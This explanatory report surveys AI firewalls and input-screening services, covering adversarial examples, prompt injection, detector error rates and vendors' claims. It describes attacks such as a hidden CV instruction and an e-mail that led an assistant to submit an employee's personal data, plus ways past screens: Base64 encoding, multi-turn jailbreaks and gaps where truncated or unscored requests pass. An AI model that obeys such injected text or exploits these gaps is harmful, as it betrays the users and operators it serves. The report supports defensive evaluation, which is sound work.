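# AI firewalls and input screening: how they detect adversarial inputs, and what they miss

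## Adversarial inputs and the screens placed in front of AI models

An AI firewall, or screening service, is a product that inspects what people and other programs send to an AI model, and often what the model sends back. It can flag or block anything that looks like an attack. The model it protects is called the guarded model. Companies buy these services because someone can craft an image, a file or a paragraph that makes a model behave in a way its operator does not want, even if the input is correctly formatted and exploits no bug in the code. Such an input is called an adversarial input. The market is still young. *LLM firewalls emerge as a new AI security layer*, a trade-press article from TechTarget, reports that one research firm estimates the market at $30 million and another at $260 million, and that vendors have not yet agreed on what to call the product.

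### Two families of adversarial input

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides attacks by whether they target predictive or generative models. Predictive models assign an input a category or a number. For example, they may identify a stop sign in a photograph, classify a file as malware or estimate how likely a payment is to be fraudulent. Generative models produce text, images or code.

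The usual attack on a predictive model is the adversarial example, an ordinary input altered slightly so that the model misclassifies it. *Adversarial Examples* (2017), a survey of the research, reprints the standard illustration, in which a small perturbation is added to a photograph of a panda. An image classifier labels the result a gibbon, though people still see a panda.

Photographs are easy for an attacker to alter, since a slight change to the brightness of any pixel still leaves a photograph. A malware author has less room, because the altered program must still run and do its damage. For this reason, Vassilev and colleagues note, attack methods built for images do not carry over readily to program files or network traffic. Real attackers often use cruder methods. Vassilev and colleagues' taxonomy describes a case in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page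 detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The phishers had cropped, masked or blurred images, with no sign of mathematical optimisation.

Language models brought the other family of adversarial inputs, prompt injection, which is text that gets a model to follow an attacker's instructions instead of the developer's. It is possible because an application usually gives its model one long text that combines the developer's instructions with material from elsewhere, such as a user's question, a web page or an e-mail. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025, gives the example of a recruiter's tool that uses a model to score CVs against a job's requirements. A candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model follows it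 as an instruction. This is indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker has no access to the tool and only writes something that the tool will later process.

Databases have a similar weakness, SQL injection, which engineers can fix with a type of query that keeps data separate from commands. David C doubts that language models will ever have such a fix. A model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the sequence of tokens before it, and nothing in that process marks some text as commands and other text as data.

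A jailbreak is a prompt with which a user gets a model to produce something its makers trained or instructed it to refuse, for instance by having it play a character without those restrictions. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes jailbreaks, in which the user works against the model's designer, from prompt injections, in which an attacker works against the user. The NIST taxonomy uses "prompt injection" more broadly, to include direct prompt injection, in which the user's own input competes with the instructions of the application's developer.

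### Measuring the size of a change

A perturbation is the difference between the altered input and the original. For example, if a grey image of three pixels has brightness values of 100, 150 and 200 on a scale from 0 to 255, and an attacker changes them to 103, 146 and 200, the perturbation is (3, −4, 0). There is more than one way to measure its size.

The L2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, found by squaring each change, adding the squares and taking the square root. For three pixels that change by 3, 4 and 0, it is √(9 + 16 + 0) = 5. The L∞ ("L-infinity") distance is the largest change to any single pixel, here 4. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) also lists L0, the number of pixels changed, here 2.

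Which of two changes is smaller can depend on which of these measures is used. Shifting all three pixels by 4 gives an L∞ distance of 4 and an L2 distance of about 6.9, while shifting only one pixel by 6 gives a distance of 6 on both measures. The gap between the two distances can be much wider in larger images. A colour picture 224 pixels square holds 150,528 brightness values, and moving every one of them by 2 produces an L∞ distance of 2 and an L2 distance of about 776.

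The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest perturbation that a test allows the attacker. *Parseval Networks* (2017) states the attacker's problem in one line:

x̃ = argmax ℓ(g(x̃, W), y), over all x̃ with ‖x̃ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε

Here x is the original input, y its correct label, g(x̃, W) the output of a network with parameters W, and ℓ the loss, a number that rises as the output gets further from the correct label. The problem is to find the input within distance ε of the original on which the network does worst. Setting p to 2 or ∞ selects the L2 or L∞ distance. The change from (100, 150, 200) to (103, 146, 200) has an L∞ distance of 4 and an L2 distance of 5, so with ε = 4 it is within budget only under L∞. A value of ε is therefore meaningful only when the distance measure is also given.

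Solving this exactly is hard, so attackers approximate. The fast gradient sign method, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), works out whether raising or lowering each pixel's value would increase the loss, then shifts all the pixels at once, each by ε in the direction that increases it. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes the ε in this method as small enough to be undetectable. *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), which documents a software library of such attacks, explains that a larger ε makes misclassification more likely but also makes the change easier for a person to notice. A screening service depends on whether a machine can detect the change, which is a separate question.

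### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

A screening service uses a detector to look for attacks. The detector scores how likely each input is to be an attack, and the service flags or blocks any input whose score reaches a threshold. The share of attacks that the detector passes as harmless is its miss rate, also called the false-negative rate. The share of harmless inputs that it flags is its false-positive rate.

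Suppose a service receives 1,100 requests, 100 of them attacks, and scores each one from 0 to 1. The table gives invented counts for two thresholds.

| Threshold | Attacks flagged | Attacks passed | Harmless flagged | Harmless passed | Miss rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 70 | 30 | 10 | 990 | 30% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 90 | 10 | 80 | 920 | 10% | 8% |

The miss rate is the share of the 100 attacks that get through, and the false-positive rate is the share of the 1,000 harmless requests that the screen flags. Lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.5 cuts the number of missed attacks from 30 to 10 but adds 70 false alarms.

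Accuracy, the share of all requests that the detector gets right, is a misleading measure. It is 96% at a threshold of 0.8 and 92% at 0.5, even though the 0.8 setting lets through three times as many attacks, because harmless requests are so much more common. A detection rate is no more informative without the false alarm rate. When Carlini and Wagner tested two detectors on small colour photographs, a task for which the designers had claimed nothing, catching 70% of the adversarial examples meant also flagging 40% of the ordinary pictures.

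### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker knows the whole system, including the model's architecture and training data. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the internals and can only send inputs and see the answers. A gray-box attacker knows part of the system, perhaps the architecture but not the parameters. Nasr and colleagues further divide the black-box case by whether the attacker sees the model's numerical scores or only its final output. The scores help an attacker by showing whether a failed attempt came close.

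Hiding a model's internals gives it only limited protection. According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent black-box methods can evade a classifier with relatively few queries, typically under 1,000. An attacker can also train a substitute model, use full knowledge of its internals to build an adversarial input, and then send that input to the real target. This often works because adversarial examples tend to transfer between models, even those with different training data.

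An attacker may know the guarded model well without knowing that a detector screens its inputs, so Carlini and Wagner grade attackers by how much they know about the detector. A zero-knowledge attacker doesn't know it exists, a limited-knowledge attacker knows its type and how it was trained, and a perfect-knowledge attacker also knows its parameters.

The meaning of a published miss rate depends on whether the test was static or adaptive. A static test runs the detector against a fixed set of attacks that were not written with that detector in mind. An adaptive attacker changes the attack in response to the detector's design or its answers. This does not require inside knowledge, since a person who rewords a blocked message and sends it again is already adapting. Nasr and colleagues complain that tests of defences for language models commonly reuse published collections of prompts, which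 worked on some earlier model when they first appeared. They prefer the older convention of computer security, which assumes that the attacker knows the system's design and has plenty of computing power. A good result on a static test is evidence only about attackers who are not trying to beat that particular detector, a group that includes some real attackers but not the determined ones.

### The borrowed word "firewall"

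In network security, "firewall" has a more definite meaning. *Guidelines on Firewalls and Firewall Policy*, a NIST guide (Scarfone and Hoffman, 2009), starts with the packet filter, a firewall's most basic feature. The filter compares each packet's source and destination addresses, its protocol, and possibly its port, a number that generally identifies the service at the receiving end, with a set of explicit rules. It ignores the packet's contents. An administrator might admit traffic to the web server's port and refuse everything else, following the guide's advice to block whatever the policy does not expressly permit. Anyone who reads the rules can predict what the filter will do with a given packet. Many packet filters cannot tell when a sender has forged an address, but the error then lies in the address, since the filter has applied its rule correctly.

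An input's source address and port are of little help in screening it for an AI model, because a prompt injection can share both with an honest question and differ only in what the text means. Rik Turner, an analyst interviewed by TechTarget, describes AI firewalls as tools that analyse the semantics, intent and context of natural language. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes "AI firewalling" as an intermediary that attempts to sort inputs into malicious and regular ones. This mostly means estimating a probability and comparing it with a threshold, which can produce both kinds of error in the table above.

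These products still use some fixed rules, such as limits on how many requests a user may send. The closest equivalent to a packet filter's ruleset would be a list of forbidden phrases, but David C warns against relying on one because an attacker can rephrase a prompt in endless ways.

The contrast with network firewalls is not absolute, because by 2009 some already compared traffic with vendors' profiles of benign activity. Scarfone and Hoffman give the example of a username 1,000 characters long, which such a firewall could treat as suspicious. They also mention "email firewalls", which block messages with suspicious content, but their guide largely leaves these out. AI firewalls have more in common with email firewalls than with packet filters. A buyer who expects an AI firewall to work like a packet filter will expect a certainty that no score can provide. David C advises caution about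 any product whose seller claims it can "stop" prompt injection.

### Three senses of "subtle"

A subtle attack is one that succeeds while barely changing the signal a detector measures. Detectors measure different signals, so an attack that is subtle to one can be obvious to another.

The change to the panda image is subtle in that its measured size is small. An attack like this defeats a detector that depends on the size of the change. Research on images has concentrated on small changes, perhaps more than the behavior of real attackers warrants. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) describes a search that found no compelling case of a real product or service in which an attacker would need an altered input that nobody could distinguish from the original. Attackers may well prefer an unnoticeable change, which is easier to deny and may keep working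 longer, but if they can't manage one, they can make a bigger change or start from a different input.

Some detectors compute an anomaly score, which measures how far an input lies from what the service has learned to treat as normal. They miss attacks that fall within the normal range. Vassilev and colleagues point out that adversarial examples may come from the same distribution as the model's training data. They also cite a proof that out-of-distribution detection has limits where normal and abnormal data overlap. For text, one common anomaly measure is perplexity, which is high when a language model predicts the text badly. An attacker who uses a computer to search for a working prompt can restrict the search to prompts with low perplexity.

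Innocuous wording also defeats a detector that looks for text resembling known attacks. OpenAI reproduces an e-mail, reported by outside researchers in 2025, that reads like a routine message about a company restructuring. It includes a short list of tasks and asks the reader's AI assistant to look up an employee's name and address and submit them to an outside site. In testing, the attack worked half the time when the user asked ChatGPT to research the day's e-mails. OpenAI argues that AI firewalls don't usually catch attacks this well developed, because spotting them is as hard as spotting a lie, often without the necessary context.

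An input can be subtle in one of these three senses and not in another. The restructuring e-mail has no measured size, because its author wrote it from scratch and there is no original to compare it with. Stickers on a road sign can make an image classifier misread it, though any driver can see them. A request in Base64, an encoding that turns text into strings of letters and digits, gets past a phrase list because it contains no suspicious phrase, but it stands out in an anomaly score because it looks nothing like ordinary prose.

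All three describe a single input, but an attack can span several. Vassilev and colleagues report a jailbreak technique, Crescendo, that uses benign-seeming prompts to lead a model to a forbidden answer over several turns of conversation. An altered image may also be the last of several hundred attempts from the same account. Query-history detection compares a request with earlier ones to spot an attack before the attacker has finished building it, and it can work even when the latest input would look harmless alone.

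## What the vendors say their products detect

### Products for classifiers

Before language models dominated the market, vendors of screening services mainly protected classifiers and relied heavily on query history to do so. HiddenLayer, a start-up in Austin, Texas, launched its Machine Learning Detection and Response product in July 2022. HiddenLayer (2022) called it the industry's "first and only" product of the kind and promised "comprehensive defense from adversarial attacks". The founders had worked together at Cylance, an antivirus company that used machine learning to recognise malware. According to *Safeguarding AI with AI Detection and Response* (Avendano, 2022), an attacker in 2019 found a way to alter malicious programs of almost any type so that Cylance's classifier rated them safe. The founders helped with the clean-up and concluded that other industries would soon have the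 same problem.

The product's client program runs on the customer's system and sends HiddenLayer a copy of every request to the model, along with the model's answer. Before the model processes a picture or a record, software converts it into a list of numbers called a vector. The client sends the request in that form, so HiddenLayer never receives the original. HiddenLayer's servers look for suspicious patterns in the traffic, using methods Avendano describes only as heuristics and machine learning. After an alert, the customer can slow or block the sender, falsify the scores the sender gets back, divert the traffic for study or call in an analyst.

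Avendano describes four demonstrations, all with attack tools that anyone could download. In one, MalwareRL attacked a malware classifier. The tool makes small changes to a malicious program without breaking it, submits the result and repeats with different changes, favouring those that moved the classifier's score towards "benign". HiddenLayer put its client around the classifier, ran the tool and got "a flurry of alerts".

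In another demonstration, HiddenLayer changed a single pixel in photographs of faces (an L0 distance of 1) and flipped the label given by an image classifier that labelled each face male or female. People often could not see the change. The attack starts with many copies of a photograph, each with one random pixel recoloured, and submits them all to the classifier. It keeps the pixels that most reduce the model's confidence, combines their positions and colours to make new candidates, and repeats.

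The credit-fraud demonstration used HopSkipJump, an attack included in Microsoft's testing tool Counterfit. HopSkipJump starts from an input that already gets the answer the attacker wants. It then changes that input step by step to resemble the one the attacker wants to pass off, staying close to the point where the model's answer would change but not crossing it. Against a fraud model, the attacker would start from a payment that passes and make it more and more like the fraudulent one.

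In the last demonstration, HiddenLayer copied a model with a tool called Knockoff Nets, which sends a model large numbers of queries and trains a replica on the answers. Its creators claimed that a faithful copy could cost as little as $30. This kind of attack can steal a model without any single query making it misbehave.

Only the malware demonstration comes with a detection result. For the other three, Avendano says one could detect the attack by watching for large batches of nearly identical images, measuring the distances between one sender's successive inputs, or comparing a period's traffic with the usual traffic. HiddenLayer chose the credit-fraud attack to test its product's detection, but Avendano does not report whether the product raised an alert.

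Even the malware result is weak evidence. Avendano gives no detection rate or false-positive rate, and mentions no harmless traffic running alongside the attack. A monitor that flagged every request would have produced the same alerts. It is also unclear whether the alerts came before the tool had made a program that evaded the classifier, when the attack could still be stopped.

In the one-pixel case, Avendano proposes to detect the search for the right pixel, which involves hundreds of similar images. The proposal does not claim that HiddenLayer can spot the one-pixel change itself, and it does not cover a finished image that a new sender submits only once.

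HiddenLayer later broadened the product and called it AI Detection and Response. An undated datasheet covers generative models as well as traditional ones and adds prompt injection and leaks of personal data to the list of threats. HiddenLayer says the product combines supervised and unsupervised learning with behavioural and static analysis to detect "a library" of attacks. The datasheet gives no error rates either.

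Robust Intelligence, now owned by Cisco, was the other prominent early company. Cisco credits it with the industry's first AI firewall. Robust Intelligence's research included an award-winning paper on data poisoning, which is tampering with the data a model learns from, but its undated product page, *Protect your AI applications with AI Firewall*, is almost entirely about language models, chatbots and agents. The company ran automated attacks against models, collected known prompt injections and jailbreaks from open and closed sources, and used both to update its detectors. It could also test a customer's model for weaknesses and generate rules to fit them. It claimed to cover "hundreds" of threat categories and to have "the greatest performance of any guardrail offering", but gave no performance figures for its own product or any other.

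### Products for language models

Language models drew larger companies into the market, several of which already sold protection for websites. Cloudflare announced its Firewall for AI in March 2024, while its prompt analysis was still in development (Cloudflare, 2024). The product extends Cloudflare's web application firewall, which checks requests to a website for signs of attack. In *Cloudflare announces Firewall for AI*, Molteni wrote that developers can best address some weaknesses, including poisoned training data, while they design and train a model. Molteni wrote that a screen in front of the model could help with prompt injection, floods of requests that need a lot of computation, and leaks of sensitive information.

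Cloudflare has since renamed the product AI Security for Apps. Cloudflare's *AI Security for Apps is now generally available* (2026) describes separate detectors that check each prompt for prompt injection, personal data and toxic topics. Customers can add their own topics; a shop might want to know when people ask its chatbot about a competitor's products.

Cloudflare's technical documentation page *Prompt injection detection* gives the clearest account of a detection signal from any of these companies. Cloudflare explains that a prompt's injection score reflects how closely it resembles known injection patterns, and warns that a threshold set to avoid false alarms "may miss subtler attacks". Its February 2026 sales brief, *AI Security for Apps*, is bolder and credits the product with "understanding the context and intent of AI interactions", although hostile intent is a different property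 from resemblance to a known attack.

Akamai, which also runs a network that carries web traffic, announced a product with the same name, Firewall for AI. Its technical documentation, *Protect your AI apps*, says the product screens language-model applications for prompt injection, jailbreaks, attempts to run code, sensitive data and harmful language. It checks the model's responses as well as the prompts.

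Microsoft previewed Prompt Shields in March 2024 and later made it generally available, describing the method only as machine learning and natural language processing. Microsoft now divides the attacks it covers into user prompt attacks and document attacks. User prompt attacks come from the person typing, and include requests to drop the rules, fake conversations pasted into a message, role-play and encoded text. Document attacks are indirect prompt injections, which Microsoft sorts by purpose into categories such as fraud, malware and information gathering. Prompt Shields can also scan what a tool returns to an agent (a model that can take actions through other software), which matters because much indirect prompt injection arrives that way.

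Google and Amazon sell screening as part of their cloud services. Google says its *Model Armor* blocks "sophisticated" prompt injection and jailbreaks and catches malicious web links. Customers choose the confidence level at which it flags content, according to Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview*. Amazon's equivalent is Bedrock Guardrails. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces tiers for content filters and denied topics* (2025) introduced a Standard tier with stronger defences against prompt attacks, available to customers who let Amazon process their requests in more than one region. The new tier also covers prompt leakage, AWS's term for prompts that try to extract the developer's confidential instructions.

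Lakera is best known for Lakera Guard, which the security company Check Point now sells as AI Guardrails. According to Agent Security Index's *Prompt-injection firewalls & guardrails*, a directory of 17 such tools last updated in November 2026, the product screens prompts, outputs, tool calls, tool responses and tool descriptions. It looks for prompt attacks, data leaks, forbidden content and agents that deviate from their policy. Cisco makes similar claims for AI Defense in an overview updated in September 2026. Cisco also lets customers build their own guardrails by describing them to an AI agent, which helps refine each rule and evaluate its accuracy over time.

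Fastly, another network company, is the newest entrant. It launched its AI Firewall on September 21 and claims that the product mitigates prompt injection and other attacks on language models (Fastly, 2026). According to Fastly's *AI Feeling Out of Control?*, the firewall runs on standard hardware, without the graphics processors that companies usually use to run large models. Fastly cites attackers who hide instructions in web pages and support tickets as a reason for the product. However, it describes screening incoming requests and does not explain how the firewall would inspect a web page that an agent fetches itself.

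Many of the specialists now belong to larger companies. Cisco says it acquired Robust Intelligence in October 2024 and calls the company's work foundational to AI Defense. Akamai has announced that it will acquire LayerX to control how people use AI in any browser. Agent Security Index, which checks its entries against vendors' sites or other public sources, lists several more deals. F5 announced in September 2025 that it had completed its purchase of CalypsoAI, whose product is now F5 AI Guardrails. Harvey announced in September 2026 that it was buying Guardrails AI, which makes an open-source framework of the same name. Prompt Security is now part of SentinelOne. The index also lists LLM Guard, an open-source scanner, as acquired, but its development stopped in July 2026.

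The table compares the products, with the methods and error rates that the vendors give alongside their claims.

| Product | What it inspects | Main threats claimed | Method disclosed | Error rates given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenLayer AI Detection and Response (undated) | Input vectors of generative and traditional models | Prompt injection, evasion, model theft, data poisoning | Supervised and unsupervised learning, behavioural and static analysis | None |
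| Robust Intelligence AI Firewall (undated, now part of Cisco) | Traffic of language-model applications | "Hundreds" of security and safety categories | Updates from automated attacks and collected examples | None |
| Cisco AI Defense (2026) | User inputs, agent responses, tool traffic | Prompt injection, tool exploitation, data leaks, toxicity | Updates from threat intelligence, custom guardrails | None |
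| Cloudflare AI Security for Apps (2026) | Prompts | Prompt injection, personal data, unsafe topics | Resemblance to known injection patterns | None, but warns of missing "subtler attacks" |
| Akamai Firewall for AI | Prompts and responses | Prompt injection, jailbreaks, data leaks, toxic output | Risk score from several indicators | None |
| Microsoft Prompt Shields | Prompts, documents, tool responses | User prompt attacks, document attacks | Machine learning and language processing | None |
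| Google Cloud Model Armor | Prompts and responses, including some images | Prompt injection, jailbreaks, malicious links, data leaks | None beyond confidence levels | None |
| AWS Bedrock Guardrails | Text and images | Jailbreaks, prompt injection, prompt leakage, harmful content | None | None |
| Lakera Guard, now Check Point AI Guardrails, per Agent Security Index | Prompts, outputs, tool traffic | Prompt attacks, data leaks, off-policy agents | None | None |
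| Fastly AI Firewall (2026) | Incoming prompts | Prompt injection and other language-model attacks | Runs without graphics processors | None |

The claims a buyer sees first leave out the two error rates needed to judge them. The products may still work well, and some vendors may have published figures elsewhere.

### What "adversarial" covers

Nearly all of these companies promise protection from something "adversarial", but they use the word differently. In 2022, HiddenLayer demonstrated altered inputs and model copying. Microsoft uses "adversarial inputs" for user prompt attacks and document attacks. Akamai's *Firewall for AI*, a product brief from March 2025, lists prompt injection separately from "Adversarial AI security", which covers protection against remote code execution, model backdoors and data poisoning.

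None of those three is an adversarial example or a prompt injection. Remote code execution means that an attacker runs code of their choosing on someone else's computer, and a crafted prompt is only one way to do that. A backdoor is behaviour that someone has hidden in a model, often by poisoning its training data, and that a particular trigger sets off.

Input screens usually can't prevent backdoors or data poisoning, because the damage is done before the model receives its first request. Filtering prompts cannot remove false records from a training set that a developer has already assembled. A screen might, however, recognise a known trigger, or block malicious feedback that a company would otherwise use to retrain its model. HiddenLayer describes something like the second case when it defines data poisoning as changing a model by "deliberately curating its inputs or feedback". Akamai does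 not explain which of these situations its claim covers.

Molteni drew this distinction for Cloudflare in 2024, but Cloudflare's marketing later blurred it. In an undated brief on its AI security products, Cloudflare claims that Firewall for AI blocks "model poisoning". Cloudflare is vaguer in the February 2026 brief, where it names model poisoning as a threat that a traditional web application firewall cannot handle and then presents AI Security for Apps as the remedy for such threats. None of the features it then lists has an obvious connection to training data.

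Akamai has also changed how it uses the term "adversarial inputs". At launch, it listed them beside unauthorised queries and large-scale data scraping. The current product page, *Firewall for AI*, lists them beside prompt injections and jailbreaks, again without a definition. The technical documentation doesn't use the term.

Vendors also use "prompt injection" to mean different things. Cloudflare applies it to any prompt designed to subvert the developer's intended behaviour, which includes many jailbreaks, and uses a single score for all of them. AWS separates jailbreaks from prompt injection. The same prompt could therefore count as an injection with one vendor and a jailbreak with another, which makes it hard to compare their coverage by reading their lists. Several vendors could truthfully say that they detect adversarial inputs and each mean something different.

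### Altered images and tabular data

HiddenLayer is the only vendor in the table that claims its product detects altered inputs to ordinary classifiers. Its datasheet covers "traditional ML models" and lists evasion, the usual security term for getting a deployed model to misclassify an input. It also mentions attackers who "change the sample". The datasheet does not name images or tabular data, although the 2022 demonstrations included a face classifier and a credit-fraud model. The datasheet is undated, so a buyer would need to ask whether the claim still holds.

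The other vendors' claims concern language models and the applications around them. According to Cloudflare's *AI Security for Apps*, documentation updated in August 2026, the detectors look for language-model prompts only in requests that use JSON, a text format that web applications use to exchange data. Fastly and Akamai also describe screening prompts, and Microsoft describes screening documents and tool responses as well. Cisco describes its red teaming, in which it attacks a customer's system to find weaknesses, as multimodal, meaning it goes beyond text, but its list of runtime guardrails includes nothing about altered images or tables of data.

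Google's and Amazon's services can screen images as well as text. Bifrost, a gateway that passes AI traffic through Google's Model Armor, can send it supported images, according to Bifrost's documentation. AWS checks images for fixed categories of content, such as hate, violence and sexual material. Checking for these categories is a different task from finding adversarial examples. A photograph of a panda that a classifier mistakes for a gibbon contains nothing hateful or violent, so a content filter that passes it has worked correctly.

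Vendors therefore now rarely claim to detect inputs altered by a small measured amount, although such inputs dominated research on adversarial examples for years. This is a sensible response to demand, since most of their customers worry about chatbots and agents. But the name "AI firewall" suggests broader protection. A bank could put one of these language-model products in front of its customer-service chatbot and still have nothing screening the model that approves its card payments.

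### Which claims a buyer could check

Vendors' claims about scope are the easiest to check and often the most useful. *Prompt Shields*, documentation from 2024, lists eight languages in which Microsoft specifically trained and tested the product. Microsoft warns that quality may vary in other languages and tells customers to do their own testing. For a firm with customers in Poland or Turkey, this is more useful than a description of advanced algorithms. Cloudflare also states a clear limit, restricting its product to JSON.

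Claims to detect a named type of attack can be tested, but they are weaker than they sound. Using Microsoft's list of attack types, a tester could write fifty role-play attacks, fifty encoded ones and several hundred harmless prompts that resemble them, then count the errors. But a vendor could truthfully say that its product "detects" role-play attacks even if it caught only five of the fifty.

Comparative claims are hard to evaluate without a stated baseline. AWS's *Safeguard tiers for guardrails policies* describes the Standard tier's filtering of content and prompt attacks as "More robust than Classic tier", and credits the Classic tier with "Established performance". AWS gives no numbers for either claim, though a customer could test the comparison by sending the same prompts to both tiers. Microsoft's claim that Prompt Shields produces "fewer false positives" because it understands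 context is harder to check, since Microsoft does not identify the product or version that produces more. AWS also says its improved filter "clearly distinguishes" jailbreaks from prompt injection "on the backend", where customers cannot see it.

Robust Intelligence's claim that its guardrail performs better than any other is untestable in practice. Checking it would require testing every rival on the same attacks and agreeing on how to weigh missed attacks against false alarms, and the company offers no such test. A single successful attack would disprove HiddenLayer's claim of "comprehensive defense," taken literally.

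The vendors' modest claims deserve more trust than their grand ones, if only because vendors have little to gain by making them. One is Cloudflare's warning about subtler attacks. Another comes from Fastly, which calls its AI Firewall a first line of defence "designed to catch common threats" and recommends using it alongside other security tools.

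## How a request is read, scored and blocked

A screening service has to intercept a request, find the part the model will read and cut it to a size the detector can take before scoring it. The service or another component then has to act on the score. An attack can get through at any of these steps, even if the detector is good.

### Intercepting the request

In Cloudflare's *AI Security for Apps Reference Architecture*, a request to a customer's website goes first to a nearby Cloudflare data centre, which inspects it before passing it to the application. Cloudflare identifies which of the site's endpoints (the addresses that receive requests) lead to a language model partly by how quickly they respond. Most language-model endpoints take more than a second, and most others take less. Some unrelated services, such as generators of QR codes and invoices, are just as slow, so Cloudflare filters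 those out. It labels the remaining endpoints and scans the traffic to them. A newly launched chatbot may go unscanned at first because Cloudflare needs to see enough valid traffic to recognise its endpoint.

A gateway sits further in, between the application and the company that supplies the model. The network-security company Cato Networks offers a guard that can run as a gateway. By then the application has usually added its own instructions and any documents it has looked up, so the gateway can inspect text that was not in the user's request when it crossed the edge.

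HiddenLayer's original client wrapped around the model itself, and Avendano says installing it could take as few as three lines of code.

### Finding the text and cutting it to size

A chatbot request typically arrives as JSON, with the prompt in one of several fields. Cloudflare's *Token counting* explains that the service looks for the prompt where the major model providers' formats put it, and falls back on the whole request body if it finds nothing there. The fallback avoids skipping prompts in unfamiliar formats, but it can cause false alarms. For example, a customer's name in another field might set off the detector for personal data.

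Sending the whole request to the detector can also hide who wrote each part. Sample code from another vendor, NeuralTrust, passes on the raw request, so the detector cannot distinguish the developer's instructions from a retrieved web page or the user's question. NeuralTrust tells developers who need that distinction to extract the user's message themselves. Microsoft keeps the parts separate in Foundry, its platform for building AI applications, and by default checks the latest user message. An attack spread over several messages therefore reaches that check one message at a time.

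Some requests are too long for the screening service to accept whole. Microsoft's *What is Azure AI Content Safety?* lists a Prompt Shields limit of 10,000 characters per prompt, roughly 1,700 English words, plus up to five documents totaling no more than another 10,000 characters. Gateway vendors still work to the 10,000-character figure in 2026. TrueFoundry warns that longer prompts fail unless the customer turns on splitting. API7's *Azure AI Content Safety Guardrails* describes a gateway, AISIX, that always sends Microsoft the full text, in as many pieces as necessary.

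Cloudflare's web application firewall rules can read only the first 128 KB of a request body on the Enterprise plan, the only plan for which Cloudflare sells prompt scanning, as a paid add-on. According to Cloudflare's reference page on request-body fields, the customer's server still receives the whole body, so those rules don't check anything after the first 128 KB before it reaches the application. A separate field records whether the body was truncated, and customers could use it to block truncated requests. Cloudflare states the limit for the firewall's general body fields, so customers would need to ask whether it also applies to the prompt scan.

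Cloudflare's *Updating the WAF maximum payload values* (2025) describes an attempt that December to raise the inspection limit to 1 MB for everyone. False positives surged in the firewall's ordinary web-attack rules, and Cloudflare reversed the change for paying customers, who can still ask for the higher limit.

### An alert, a score or a verdict

HiddenLayer's client sent each input vector together with the model's prediction, so the model had already answered before HiddenLayer could analyse the request. Blocking the sender would stop only later requests, which is useful against attacks that need hundreds of queries. An alert went to the customer's security tools, labelled with the matching tactic from ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on machine learning. Avendano says another reason to analyse the data in the cloud is to keep the detection methods hidden from attackers.

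Cloudflare scores each request from 1 to 99. A score of 1 to 19 means a high likelihood of prompt injection, 20 to 49 a moderate likelihood and 50 to 99 a low one. Cloudflare writes the score into a field, and the customer's rules determine what happens to the request. If the customer has not set a rule, an attack that scores 3 appears in the customer's analytics but still reaches the model.

The application sends the user's prompt and a list of documents to Microsoft's Prompt Shields, which returns one true-or-false value for the prompt and one for each document. The customer learns which document looks suspicious, but gets no score to compare with a threshold of its own. In Foundry, Microsoft returns two values, "detected" and "filtered". If the customer has set the control to annotate rather than block, an attack can come back as detected but not filtered, which means the service let it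 through.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a bookshop has a chatbot behind Cloudflare and has written three rules, all based on examples in Cloudflare's documentation:

1. Block the request if its injection score is below 20.
2. Block it if its injection score is below 30 and its bot score, which is low for automated senders, is below 20.
3. Challenge the sender if the injection score is below 40. A challenge puts an extra hurdle in the sender's way without refusing the request outright.

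A visitor asks the chatbot for a short story about a robot librarian who forgets its rules and reads out its secret orders. The request is harmless, though Cloudflare acknowledges that creative writing can resemble an injection. The data centre finds the prompt in the JSON and runs its detectors. Suppose the injection score is 24 and the bot score is 70. The first rule does not apply because 24 is above 20, and the second does not apply because the bot score is too high. The third rule applies, so the visitor gets a challenge, passes it and receives the story. The table gives the results for other invented scores.

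| Injection score | Bot score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 70 | Blocked by rule 1 |
| 24 | 70 | Challenged by rule 3 |
| 24 | 5 | Blocked by rule 2 |
| 55 | 5 | Passed |
| 100 | 5 | Passed without a score |

The 100 in the last row is a special value for requests that Cloudflare did not score, according to Cloudflare's *cf.llm.prompt.injection_score*. A rule that acts only on low scores lets these requests through, so a customer who wants to stop unscored prompts needs a separate rule.

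A score may be missing because a detector took too long. In *Block unsafe prompts targeting your LLM endpoints with Firewall for AI*, Radwan and Deschamps describe a design in which the detectors run in parallel, so the slowest one sets the delay. After two seconds, the service stops waiting and uses whatever results it has. They wrote this shortly before Cloudflare added its injection detector. If the same cut-off applies to that detector, a request could continue without an injection score when the detector runs late.

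Customers can also limit the rate of requests instead of blocking them. In one example from Cloudflare's documentation, each IP address can send up to ten prompts per minute that are longer than 2,000 tokens. According to Cloudflare's *Log mode versus production mode*, log mode keeps an encrypted copy of the full request for evaluation and for choosing thresholds, while production mode records only metadata. Neither mode keeps the model's response, so customers cannot tell from these logs whether an attack worked.

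### What each design cannot see

HiddenLayer's client forwarded the same numbers that the model processed, which was an advantage because the detector and the model received the same input. But HiddenLayer could not turn the numbers back into a photograph or a payment record, so nobody there could look at a flagged picture.

Cloudflare's detectors scan only the text of incoming JSON requests, so they don't check files that users upload in other formats for prompts. They also miss content that an agent fetches after the request. If a user asks an agent to summarise a web page, Cloudflare can score the question but not the page, which may contain the attack.

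Prompt Shields can check that page if the application submits it as a document. Foundry's scan of tool responses could also catch the attack, though Microsoft describes the scan as a preview and offers it only for agents. Prompt Shields accepts only text documents, so it can't detect an instruction inside a picture unless other software first extracts the text.

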